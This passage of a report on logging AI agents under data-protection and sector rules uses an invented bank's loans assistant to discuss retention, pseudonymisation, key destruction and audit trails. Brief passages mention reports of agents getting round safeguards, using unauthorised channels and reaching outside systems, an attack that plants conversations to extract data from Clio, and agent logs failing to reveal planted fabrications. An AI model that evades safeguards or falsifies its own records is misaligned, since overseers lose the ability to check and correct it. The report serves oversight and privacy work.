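Data minimisation therefore makes the right of access harder to satisfy. Article 11 of the GDPR eases the problem by not requiring an organisation to keep extra identifying data solely to comply with the regulation. But a bank that can trace every time an employee views a customer file will struggle to justify being unable to do the same for its assistant. A list of customer numbers without names, incomes or payments would show whose records the assistant retrieved, with far less data than a full copy of the results. Any copy the bank gives the borrower must leave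 out the other 3,999 customers.

Borrowers can also ask the bank to erase their data. The bank can refuse for data it needs to meet a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, but it has to apply these exceptions to each piece of data separately. For example, a duty to keep the time and type of a query would not justify keeping a record of the borrower's income.

### The log also monitors employees

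The log shows what each analyst asked, when they asked it and how often the first attempt failed. A manager could use it to rank analysts by speed or to find out who works late. Both would be new purposes for the log, and staff who expected such uses might stop asking the assistant questions that made them look ignorant.

When employers monitor workers, national employment law often applies in addition to the GDPR. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say in introducing technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a case about an employer's monitoring of private messages, the European Court of Human Rights considered whether the employee had notice, how far the monitoring went, what reason the employer had and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

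The bank should therefore tell analysts what the log contains, who reads it and whether it can affect their appraisal. It could let investigators look up an analyst's identity after an alert but give managers only team totals. For high-risk systems, the AI Act separately requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work. A notice about the AI does not explain the log, so the bank should tell staff about both.

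### The ICO's questions about agents

The GDPR's principles predate AI agents, and regulators are still working out how to apply those principles to agents. The UK has its own version of the GDPR. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agents, states that organisations remain responsible for the personal data their agents use. The ICO (2026) said in May that it planned dedicated guidance on agentic AI during 2026/27.

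On 8 October the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced enquiries into agents. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) says the ICO had contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards. A second-hand account, *AI代理自主性惹議 英國監管機構要求十大開發商強化數據保護* (商傳媒, 2026), names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute as recipients of the enquiries. It describes reports of agents using unauthorised communication channels and reaching outside systems such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The enquiries are not findings that any of these organisations broke the law.

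The ICO opened a call for evidence the same day and closed it on 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document that sets out how the ICO currently reads the law under six themes. The document is not binding, but the responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will consider when it enforces the law.

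A second article, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026), counts 30 requests for evidence, plus seven survey questions. The table lists the ones most relevant to logs, each with an answer the invented bank could give if it also operated in the UK.

| Theme | What the ICO asked about | What the bank could show |
|---|---|---|
| Data security (5 requests) | Logs that record the agent's identity with its actions, and make tampering evident | The assistant's own account on each tool call, and a hash chain with an outside copy |
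| Transparency (8) | Summaries after a task and audit trails of what an agent did and with whose data | A list of data sources beside each report |
| Accountability (5) | What developers should tell deployers about who is responsible for the data | The contract with the software firm |
| Automated decisions (5) | How logging supports lawful decisions made in several stages | The link from each query to any later decision about a borrower |
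| Fairness and purpose (3) | Real examples of checks on whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one | Its review of the lending manager's request for scores |

The request for audit trails showing "with whose data" an agent worked is the hardest for the bank to meet, for the same reason that the borrower's request for access is hard. The ICO acknowledges that policy alone can't solve many of these problems. As of 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's report on online advertising, still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. For now, the ICO's questions show which evidence it considers important, but not how much of it the law requires.

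### Sector rules in the United States and Canada

Other regulators have different aims. Rules for US securities firms are meant to preserve business communications, health rules are meant to help detect improper access to patients' data, and Canada's banking guideline is meant to control unreliable models.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Preserve listed records, including communications about the firm's business | Three or six years for most types |
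| FINRA Rule 4511 | Member firms of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body | Preserve the books and records that FINRA's rules require | Six years if no other rule sets a period |
| HIPAA Security Rule, audit controls | US healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | Record and examine activity in systems with electronic health data | None stated for raw activity logs |
| Guideline E-23 | Canada's federally regulated financial institutions, from 1 May 2027 | Identify, rate, document and monitor models, including AI | No fixed period for traces |

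Only the rules for broker-dealers clearly require firms to keep the text of messages. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule, a firm must preserve each covered message in full, not just a record that it was sent. Since 2023, firms have been able to use either storage that nobody can overwrite or a system with a complete audit trail, which lets them recreate an original after it is changed or deleted. For an assistant's final report, the second option resembles a document's version history. It would be far more troublesome for a trace full of customers' data, because the firm would have to be able to restore anything it deleted during the required retention period.

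FINRA treats its rules as technology-neutral, so they still apply when a firm uses AI to write a message. Its 2026 annual oversight report suggests storing prompt and output logs for accountability, and tracking which model version the firm used and when. This suggestion does not establish that every prompt is a record the firm must keep for years.

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, and to review audit logs and access reports regularly. A log showing that an assistant opened a patient's file for a particular nurse would help meet this duty without including the diagnosis. The rule also requires hospitals to keep certain documentation for six years, such as security policies and records of actions it says to document. Some organisations cautiously keep all their audit logs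 that long, though the rule doesn't clearly require it. US health officials proposed a stricter version in January 2025, so a hospital should check the current wording before designing its system.

HIPAA also generally requires organisations to limit uses and disclosures of patients' data to the minimum necessary, with exceptions that include disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment. An assistant that helps with billing should not load a patient's full medical history or accidentally keep one in its log.

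Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline defines models broadly enough to include AI systems such as the loans assistant. An institution has to know which models it uses, rate their risk and check that they still work, with more scrutiny for riskier ones. Records of versions, errors and changes of use would help it do this. A complete transcript might help validate the assistant, but the guideline does not require one for every run.

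### When an assistant's output becomes a record

None of these rules covers every prompt, intermediate result and draft. The best guide is usually how people used the text, which matters more than who or what wrote it.

Suppose a US broker-dealer used an assistant like the bank's to explain losses on customers' loans. If an analyst emailed the one-page report to the head of risk, the SEC's rule would probably cover it as an internal communication about the firm's business. If the assistant sent the explanation directly to a customer, the firm would have to keep that message as it would keep one from an employee.

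It is harder to decide whether the analyst's prompt is a record. One view is that it resembles a search or a rough calculation, because no other person receives it. The opposing view is that the prompt and answer replace an exchange with a junior colleague, which would have been a record if it took place by email. The case for treating the prompt as a record is stronger when it contains an instruction that explains a later decision, such as "leave the failed loans out of the report". Neither rule mentions prompts, so a firm has to decide for itself and write down its reasons.

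Intermediate results look even less like communications. The 4,000 rows passed from a database to a model and then to Python, and perhaps no person ever read them. They could still become important evidence if the report misled someone. Useful evidence is a wider category than the records a rule requires, and a firm that treats the two as the same will keep far too much.

In healthcare, HIPAA gives patients a right to see records that an organisation uses to make decisions about them. If a doctor relies on an assistant's summary when choosing a treatment, that right probably covers the summary, even if nobody filed it in the usual place. It is much less certain to cover the assistant's discarded drafts.

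At the EU bank, the arrears report becomes a business record when managers rely on it, for example to change how much money the bank sets aside for bad loans. The bank should then retain it under the rules for that kind of report. The trace behind the report has a separate purpose, and the bank can keep it for less time.

### Resolving the conflict for the arrears run

The bank can work through each part of the run separately. It should start with the exact wording of any rule that requires a record, because a duty to log events doesn't require keeping every payload. DORA's rules give the bank a reason to record access to the borrowers table, and the AI Act would add others if the assistant became high-risk. Neither requires the bank to routinely copy every name the query returned.

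| Part of the run | Reason to keep it | A reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Time, user, tool, versions and policy decisions | Security duties now; AI Act duties if high-risk | Keep for every run, for at least six months if high-risk |
| Query and Python code | Investigating errors and complaints | Keep for a period linked to the time customers have to complain |
| The 4,000 borrowers' records | No general duty | Delete unless somebody flags the run |
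| Model's written reasoning | No general duty | Delete soonest |
| Final report | Managers relied on it | Keep as long as other reports of the same kind |

A six-month minimum for keeping logs is compatible with a ban on keeping data longer than necessary, because the minimum makes it necessary to keep the logs for six months. After that, the bank needs another reason to keep an entry. If it wants to keep one for two years, the time limit for a legal claim could justify the other 18 months, but it may justify keeping only the query and not the rest of the trace.

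Under the GDPR, a legal obligation is a lawful basis for processing personal data only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state. If the bank's American affiliate had to follow the SEC's rule, the bank could not cite that rule as its legal obligation under the GDPR. It might be able to rely on legitimate interests instead, but it would have to show that it needed the particular records and had considered the effect on customers. It would also need a lawful way to transfer the records to the United States.

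A valid reason for storing data does not permit unrelated uses of it. If the bank holds six months of queries and a development team wants to train a cheaper model on them, the GDPR's test for a new purpose requires the bank to weigh how closely that purpose relates to the old one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for people and the safeguards. Borrowers whose details appear in a security log would not expect those details to be used for training. Using the same log to find other runs affected by a faulty query tool is much easier to justify, because it serves the purpose for which the bank kept the log.

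A litigation hold, which is an instruction to preserve material relevant to a lawsuit or investigation, can override the deletion schedule. In the United States, the duty to preserve can begin before anyone files a case, once a party reasonably expects one. The *New York Times* dispute showed how broad a court's preservation order can be. If a borrower sued over the October report, the bank would have to stop deleting the relevant records immediately, including full results if they still existed. It would not have to recreate results it had already deleted under a normal, consistently applied schedule.

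The hold should name the runs, dates and types of data it covers. The bank can move those records to storage that only its lawyers and investigators can access, and continue deleting everything else. A request from an American court would not by itself be enough for the bank to send the records abroad, because the GDPR limits the recognition of foreign orders and sets separate conditions for transfers. The bank might need to ask the court for a narrower request or stronger confidentiality terms.

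Someone also has to lift the hold. Lawyers have much less reason to remember this than to remember to start one, so a case that settled in 2027 could leave borrowers' records in storage for years. Each hold should have a named owner and a review date. When the case closes, the bank should delete any record whose ordinary retention period has expired.

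## Keeping less data without losing the evidence

The bank wants to delete most of the borrower data the arrears run collected, but still be able to answer questions about the run in December. The table lists eight methods it could combine.

| Method | What it removes | What the bank can still prove | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending tools less data | Details a tool doesn't need | What the tool received | It misses an identifier or removes something the task needed |
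| Redacting fields | Chosen fields, before they reach the log | That a call of this kind took place | Identifiers turn up in unexpected places |
| Pseudonyms | Names and customer numbers | That two entries concern the same person | Somebody guesses the input or gets the key |
| References to source data | The log's own copy | Where the data came from | The source changes |
| Separate, sealed payloads | Everyday access to content | Almost everything, once opened | Approvers stop reading, or someone loses the key |
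| Sampling | Most payloads | How common a fault is | The run in question is probably missing |
| Destroying keys | Old payloads, including backup copies | That the entry existed and nobody altered it | A copy of the key survives |
| Aggregate analysis | Individual runs | Trends | It can't explain one incident |

### Sending tools less data

*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a program that sits between an assistant and its tools and edits each call before the tool runs. In the paper's example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist, and the assistant sends the weather service the full name and address of a cancer hospital, although the service needs only the city.

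The program looks for sensitive items in the call and uses the tool's description of its inputs to decide which ones the tool needs. It then applies one of four operations:

- **Removal** deletes an optional field.
- **Generalisation** makes a value less precise, for example by replacing a street address with a city.
- **Substitution** inserts a harmless placeholder, such as a made-up email address.
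- **Truncation** shortens a value, for example by rounding map coordinates.

To measure the benefit, Li and Xu give each call a privacy cost, the sum of S × E × N over every sensitive item found. S is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. E ranges from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. N is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. The hospital's name scores 4, and its street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. Sending only "New York, NY" reduces the total to 0.

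They tested the program on 307 tool calls that three models produced from 90 invented scenarios. The privacy cost fell by 81.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, 90.0% for GPT-4o and 92.0% for Claude Sonnet. The median delay was 1.77 milliseconds. Every rewritten call remained valid, meaning it kept the fields the tool required, but a valid call can still give a useless answer. When the researchers ran 20 tasks from start to finish against simulated tools, 16 gave equivalent results. In the other four, the program had removed an address from a request for directions. With so few tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

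The reductions also cover only the sensitive items that the program detected. Its standard version found 43.5% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses, and adding software that recognises names raised this to 73.9%. The program passed anything it missed to the tool unchanged. It also rewrote 10% of the 20 scenarios that contained nothing sensitive.

ToolMinimize would not help much with the arrears run, because the assistant's mistake there was fetching too much. The bank could apply the same idea in its query tool by dropping the name column whenever the stated purpose of a query is to calculate totals. The log should then record which column the tool dropped and why. If the log kept the original version of every call, it would still contain the removed data.

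### Redacting fields before they reach the log

In *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, Oswal (2026) classifies individual fields, rather than treating every email as sensitive and every database query as safe, as a crude filter might. The number of attachments can be logged unchanged. The log keeps only the domain of the recipient's address, which is enough to check whether the email left the company. The subject line and any unclassified fields never leave the system where the assistant runs.

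After redaction, an auditor usually cannot tell what the original said. Oswal's system therefore calculates a hash of the full set of arguments before removing anything, and logs it. If the bank later finds a copy of the email, it can check the copy against the hash. The bank can also change its redaction rules without invalidating old entries. But the assistant's own software calculates the hash, so compromised software could log a false one.

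Oswal reports a failure in a rule meant to remove identifiers from file paths. The rule recognised an identifier only if a part of the path was all digits or had a standard format, so it left "patient-record-778812" untouched because the number was attached to words. A test caught the mistake by searching the whole output for the sensitive value. The fix was to drop the last part of every path, which meant that rules about file names could no longer be written.

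The bank should do the same with the notes column in its borrowers table, because leaving out the whole column is safer than trying to find every name and illness in it. Oswal's system runs only in a few private pilots, so there is little evidence of how often such rules fail in ordinary use.

### Why a plain hash is a poor pseudonym

The bank may want to know which borrowers a query returned without storing their names. Logging a hash of each customer number would not be enough to hide their identities. Although a hash can't be reversed directly, anyone with the log could hash every possible customer number and look for matches. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so a laptop that tries ten million a second could identify every customer in the log within 100 seconds.

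Spain's data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, warn that people may be identifiable from hashed data in their joint paper, *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique* (2019). The risk rises when someone knows what kind of data was hashed, such as phone numbers from one Spanish operator, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing*.

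The paper's remedies include adding a random value, called a salt, to each number before hashing it. But if the log stores the salts beside the hashes, a thief only has to repeat the search for each borrower. For 4,000 borrowers, that would take the same laptop less than five days. Different salts would also prevent the bank from seeing that two runs had read the same person's record.

A keyed hash works better:

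pseudonym = HMAC(key, customer number)

HMAC is a standard way of mixing a secret key into a hash. The same customer always gets the same pseudonym, but nobody can test a guess without the key. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try.

Neither the people who read the log nor the assistant should hold the key. In guidance described in Mondaq's *EDPB Release Pseudonymization Guidelines to Enhance GDPR Compliance*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection regulators, calls for storing such keys separately and protecting them. At the bank, a small service run by the compliance department could hold the key. The query tool would send customer numbers to the service and receive pseudonyms, and an investigator could ask the service for one customer's pseudonym at a time.

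The service also has to limit requests, because someone who can request a billion pseudonyms can match them to customers without the key. The query tool needs about 400,000 pseudonyms a day. At that rate, trying every nine-digit number would take almost seven years, but someone with a list of a million real customers could finish in two and a half days. The service should therefore give investigators a much lower limit than the query tool, and raise an alert if requests from either suddenly increase.

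Pseudonyms remain personal data, so borrowers keep their rights over them. PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025* describes an exception in the EDPB's draft for organisations that can show they are unable to identify the person. The bank could not use this exception while it held the key. A pseudonym also doesn't hide who the borrower is if other columns give their village, age and exact income.

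### Pointing to the source instead of copying it

The loans database already holds the borrowers' records, so the log could store the query and a reference to the tables it read instead of a second copy. But if the tables change, as they do whenever a borrower catches up with payments, the reference no longer leads to the data the query returned.

Some databases keep old versions of their rows and can answer a query as of a given date. If the bank's database does this, the log needs to include the exact time and the version of the tables, and should include a keyed hash of the result, calculated with the rows in a fixed order. If the bank repeats the query as of 14 October and gets the same hash, it has recovered exactly what the assistant received. If the hash differs, the bank knows something has changed but can't tell what.

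This method also depends on the database keeping its old rows long enough. If the database team deletes history after 30 days to save space, it destroys evidence that the monitoring team relies on, perhaps without either team knowing. Web pages are even less dependable because their owners can change or delete them at any time. The bank should save copies of these pages, which will rarely contain borrowers' data.

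### Sealing the payload

The bank can keep metadata in one store and payloads in another. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested such a design. Each event has a small record containing the time, the tool and a hash of the payload, and the encrypted payload is stored separately. The complete system used 512 bytes per event, not counting the payloads, and added a median of about 48 microseconds.

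To protect a complete log, Surapani and colleagues recommend encrypting selected fields, limiting access by purpose and managing how long data is kept. If the payloads are encrypted, someone who breaks into the metadata store can see that an analyst queried the borrowers table, but not the borrowers' incomes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues give every event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just three keys, but the auditor still has to work out which three events matter. In one of the researchers' invented incidents, a text search for safety checks in an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of structured fields returned only the relevant one. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the searches, so the size of the difference means little, but the result is a good reason to keep detailed metadata when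 the payload is sealed.

The bank could require two people to approve each opening, for example by splitting the key in two. The bank generates a random number A of the same length as the key K and calculates B = K ⊕ A, where ⊕ means comparing the two bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. One person holds A and the other holds B. Neither half alone reveals anything about K, but combining them with ⊕ recovers it.

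Someone from security and someone from compliance would be a sensible pair, since they don't report to the same manager. The log should record each person's reason, the run number and the time. Dual approval fails if both people approve everything, so the bank should count how many requests they refuse. If either loses their half of the key, the evidence is gone, so each needs a deputy with a protected copy. The key can't protect data after someone has opened it, so investigators should read payloads in a viewer that doesn't allow downloads.

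### Sampling, triggers and buffers

Keeping everything from 200,000 tool calls a day, at an average of 50 kB per call, would take about 10 GB of storage daily. Storing that much is cheap, and the reason to keep less is the number of customer records it contains.

Suppose the bank keeps the payloads of a random 5% of runs, and a fault affects ten runs in a month. Each of the ten has a 95% chance of being left out, so the chance that the bank has none of them is 0.95^10, or about 60%. It therefore has about a 40% chance of holding at least one. In general:

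chance of holding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here p is the share of runs kept and k is the number of harmful runs.

| Share of runs kept | 1 harmful run | 10 harmful runs | 50 harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling is good for finding common faults and estimating how often they occur, but it works poorly for complaints. A borrower asks about one particular run, and the bank has only a 5% chance of holding that run's payload.

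The bank should sample whole runs. If it kept a random 5% of tool calls, it would almost never have all 20 calls of one run, and might have a faulty result without the query that produced it. The harness can compute a keyed hash of each run number and keep the runs whose hashes fall in the lowest 5% of possible values. Every component with access to the key service then makes the same choice, and the assistant can't predict which runs the bank will keep.

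A trigger keeps the payload when a check finds something suspicious. With the check from the earlier example, which flags about 104 runs a day, a trigger would keep four or five of the day's five harmful runs. A random sample of 104 runs a day would include a harmful one about once every 19 days. The bank still needs both methods, because a trigger misses any kind of harm that nobody thought to check for, and a random sample is as likely to include those runs as any others.

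A buffer that lasts until the end of the run saves what came before a trigger only if the check happens during the run. Some warnings come later, for example when an analyst notices an impossible figure the next morning, or when the nightly comparison with the database's log finds a missing query. Keeping the buffer for three days would cover a weekend. It would then hold about 30 GB and 1.2 million copies of customer records, so the bank should seal it and have the harness automatically delete each run after three days.

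### Deletion by destroying the key

Deleting a payload is difficult if copies remain in backups, and dangerous if a hash chain depends on it. Encryption helps with both problems. The harness encrypts each run's payload with a separate random key, and adds this hash to the chain:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || m_i || H(c_i))

Here m_i is the metadata of entry i and c_i is its encrypted payload. When the retention period ends, the bank destroys the key, which makes every copy of c_i unreadable, including those in backups. It can then delete c_i from the main store. The log keeps the short value H(c_i), which is all the chain uses from the payload, so an auditor who recalculates the chain still gets the same result.

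After deletion, the bank can still prove when the entry was made, what metadata it had and where it came in the run, but it can no longer show what the payload contained. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar system that clears old payloads, keeps their rows and records the deletion in a new entry on the chain. Without that entry, an auditor couldn't tell a scheduled deletion from someone destroying evidence.

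Bindschaedler and colleagues hash the readable payload. If the payload is short, such as one borrower's income, someone could recover it from a plain hash by guessing values, even after the bank has destroyed the key. Hashing the encrypted version prevents this.

Destroying a key only works if no one can regenerate it. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, a master secret generates a key for each batch of events, and the batch key generates a key for each event. They warn that deleting an event's key isn't enough, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate it. By the same logic, anyone with the master secret can recalculate the batch key. Independent random keys avoid this problem, and storing 10,000 of them a day takes only 320 kB. The bank must exclude these keys from its ordinary backups, or restoring a backup could make deleted payloads readable again.

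It is less certain whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues think it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person. In a 2025 draft quoted in PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines*, the EDPB warned that even perfect encryption "will be overtaken by time" if a blockchain is kept indefinitely. The EDPB published the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July. The bank's log isn't a blockchain, but encrypted copies of it could also outlast the encryption, so the bank should let old backups expire as well.

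### What totals can show

Aggregate analysis looks for patterns across many conversations without showing anyone the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built for this purpose. One model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few users or conversations, and has a model describe each remaining group. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

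Clio sorted almost 20,000 synthetic conversations by topic with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam, a pattern that no single conversation would have revealed. The published study left out business and API customers, so it would not have included the bank's conversations.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it, according to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Each group studied about 250,000 conversations but saw only categories and percentages. If a question is badly worded, the model can put conversations in the wrong category, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that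 if the model is asked to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small.

Totals can also reveal individuals. The appendix describes a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system hides the third category because it is too small, but subtraction shows that it contains one conversation. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed.

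In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success attacking their own copy of Clio. By planting conversations in the data, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack on the real system possible but impractical, partly because it samples conversations at random and publishes the sampling dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. At the bank, the risk would be greatest for the customer version of the assistant, since customers could plant text in its data.

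Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form, an analysis M satisfies it if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results R:

P(M(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in R)

A small ε means adding or removing one record hardly changes the result. With ε = 0.1, that change can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system with this kind of guarantee for studying chatbot use. Google has since used it to study requests to its Nano Banana image tool without looking at individual images or conversations, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

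The same guarantee makes the results useless for investigating a single incident. If the arrears run could noticeably change the published total, the system would have failed to protect that run. Clio doesn't offer this guarantee, but Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* also rules out analysing any particular person's or customer's behaviour.

The bank could still use totals to watch for trends, such as a rise in queries that return names, and keep them after deleting the runs they came from. It should first check that the totals are anonymous. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) describes a new draft test for anonymity, which was open for comment until 30 October.

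### A retention schedule for the loans assistant

Suppose customers have a year to complain, and the bank allows an extra month for complaints to reach the right team. The schedule below uses the four monitoring levels. "Flagged" includes runs chosen at random for review.

| Data | Level 1 | Level 2 | Levels 3 and 4 | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata, including policy decisions and row counts | 6 months | 13 months | 13 months | Monitoring team |
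| Queries and Python code | 6 months | 13 months | 13 months | Investigators |
| Pseudonyms of borrowers whose records the assistant read | None | 13 months | 13 months | Team that answers customers' requests |
| Full results | 3 days, for a small sample | 3 days; 30 if flagged | 3 days; 90 if flagged | Investigators, with two approvals |
| Web pages read and data sent out | None | None | 90 days; addresses for 13 months | Security team, with two approvals for data sent out |
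| Model's written reasoning | 1 day | 1 day; 30 if flagged | 1 day; 90 if flagged | Investigators, with two approvals |
| Whole conversations with customers | None | None | 13 months, at Level 4 only | Complaints team |
| Final report | Same as similar reports | Same as similar reports | Same as similar reports | Its recipients and investigators |

The retention periods are judgements, and a bank whose complaints arrive more slowly would need longer ones, but they greatly reduce the amount of customer data held. If the bank kept every result for 13 months, it would hold about 158 million copies of customer records. If it instead ran the assistant at Level 3 and flagged a tenth of the runs that fetch 4,000 records, it would hold about 1.2 million copies in the three-day buffer and 3.6 million from flagged runs, which together are 3% as many.

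The query tool has to create the pseudonyms itself, because the assistant asked for names, incomes and payment histories and might not have asked for customer numbers. The tool can fetch the numbers separately, turn them into pseudonyms for the log and leave the numbers out of the result it gives the model.

### A complaint, a leak and an erasure request

On 10 December a borrower complains and asks whether the assistant read her file in October. Nobody had flagged the run, so the bank had deleted the full results on 17 October. The customer team gets her pseudonym from the key service, searches for it and finds run 58213. The customer team can then tell her that the assistant read her name, income and payment history on 14 October for the credit risk team, and which model company received them.

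If she also claims that the assistant used the wrong income, the bank has to repeat the query as of 14 October and compare the hashes. It can do this only if the database still has the old rows. Otherwise it can check the Python code for mistakes but can't show which income the assistant saw.

On 20 January someone finds 300 borrowers' incomes on a public website. The bank looks up the borrowers' pseudonyms and finds that only run 58213 read all of their records. That run may be the source of the leak, but the data could also have come from an employee or another system.

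The log still lists the web addresses that the assistant contacted. If one of them belongs to the website, the bank has strong evidence of what happened. But the bank deleted the text of the requests on 12 January, after 90 days, so it can't confirm what the assistant sent. It could keep that text for longer, which would mean storing more personal data. Or it could log a keyed hash of each request and test it against the leaked file, but the hash would match only if the assistant had sent the text in exactly that form.

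Clearing the assistant would be harder than implicating it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that one authentic record can prove a violation, but ruling one out requires independent records that would have shown it. The paper cites an experiment in which a hash chain over an agent's own log detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software detected all 28. The bank should therefore also keep its network's records of outside connections for 13 months, though these need to include only addresses, times and amounts of data.

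On 15 October a borrower asks the bank to erase his data. The sealed results from the previous day still include his record, encrypted under the same key as 3,999 others. The GDPR normally gives the bank a month to respond, so it can wait for the harness to destroy the key on schedule in two days. If somebody had flagged the run, the bank would have to decide whether it needed his record for the investigation. If it didn't, it could decrypt the results, remove his record and encrypt the rest under a new key.

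His pseudonym would remain for 13 months. The bank may have grounds to keep it, for example to defend a legal claim, but should be able to delete it otherwise. If the chain contains one hash of the whole list, nobody could check the list after the deletion. A Merkle tree, which Bindschaedler and colleagues also use, solves this by hashing the entries in pairs, then the resulting hashes in pairs, until only one is left. The bank can delete one pseudonym, keep its hash and still prove with 12 hashes that any other entry is genuine. Each entry also needs its own random value, which the bank deletes with the pseudonym. Otherwise the bank could recreate the deleted entry's hash from his customer number.

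A search by pseudonym won't find his name in free text, such as an analyst's question about him or a query that looked him up by name. The query tool can reduce the problem by logging the query with a blank where the name was and storing the name as a pseudonym. For questions and reports, the bank has to search the text itself for his name and misspellings of it.
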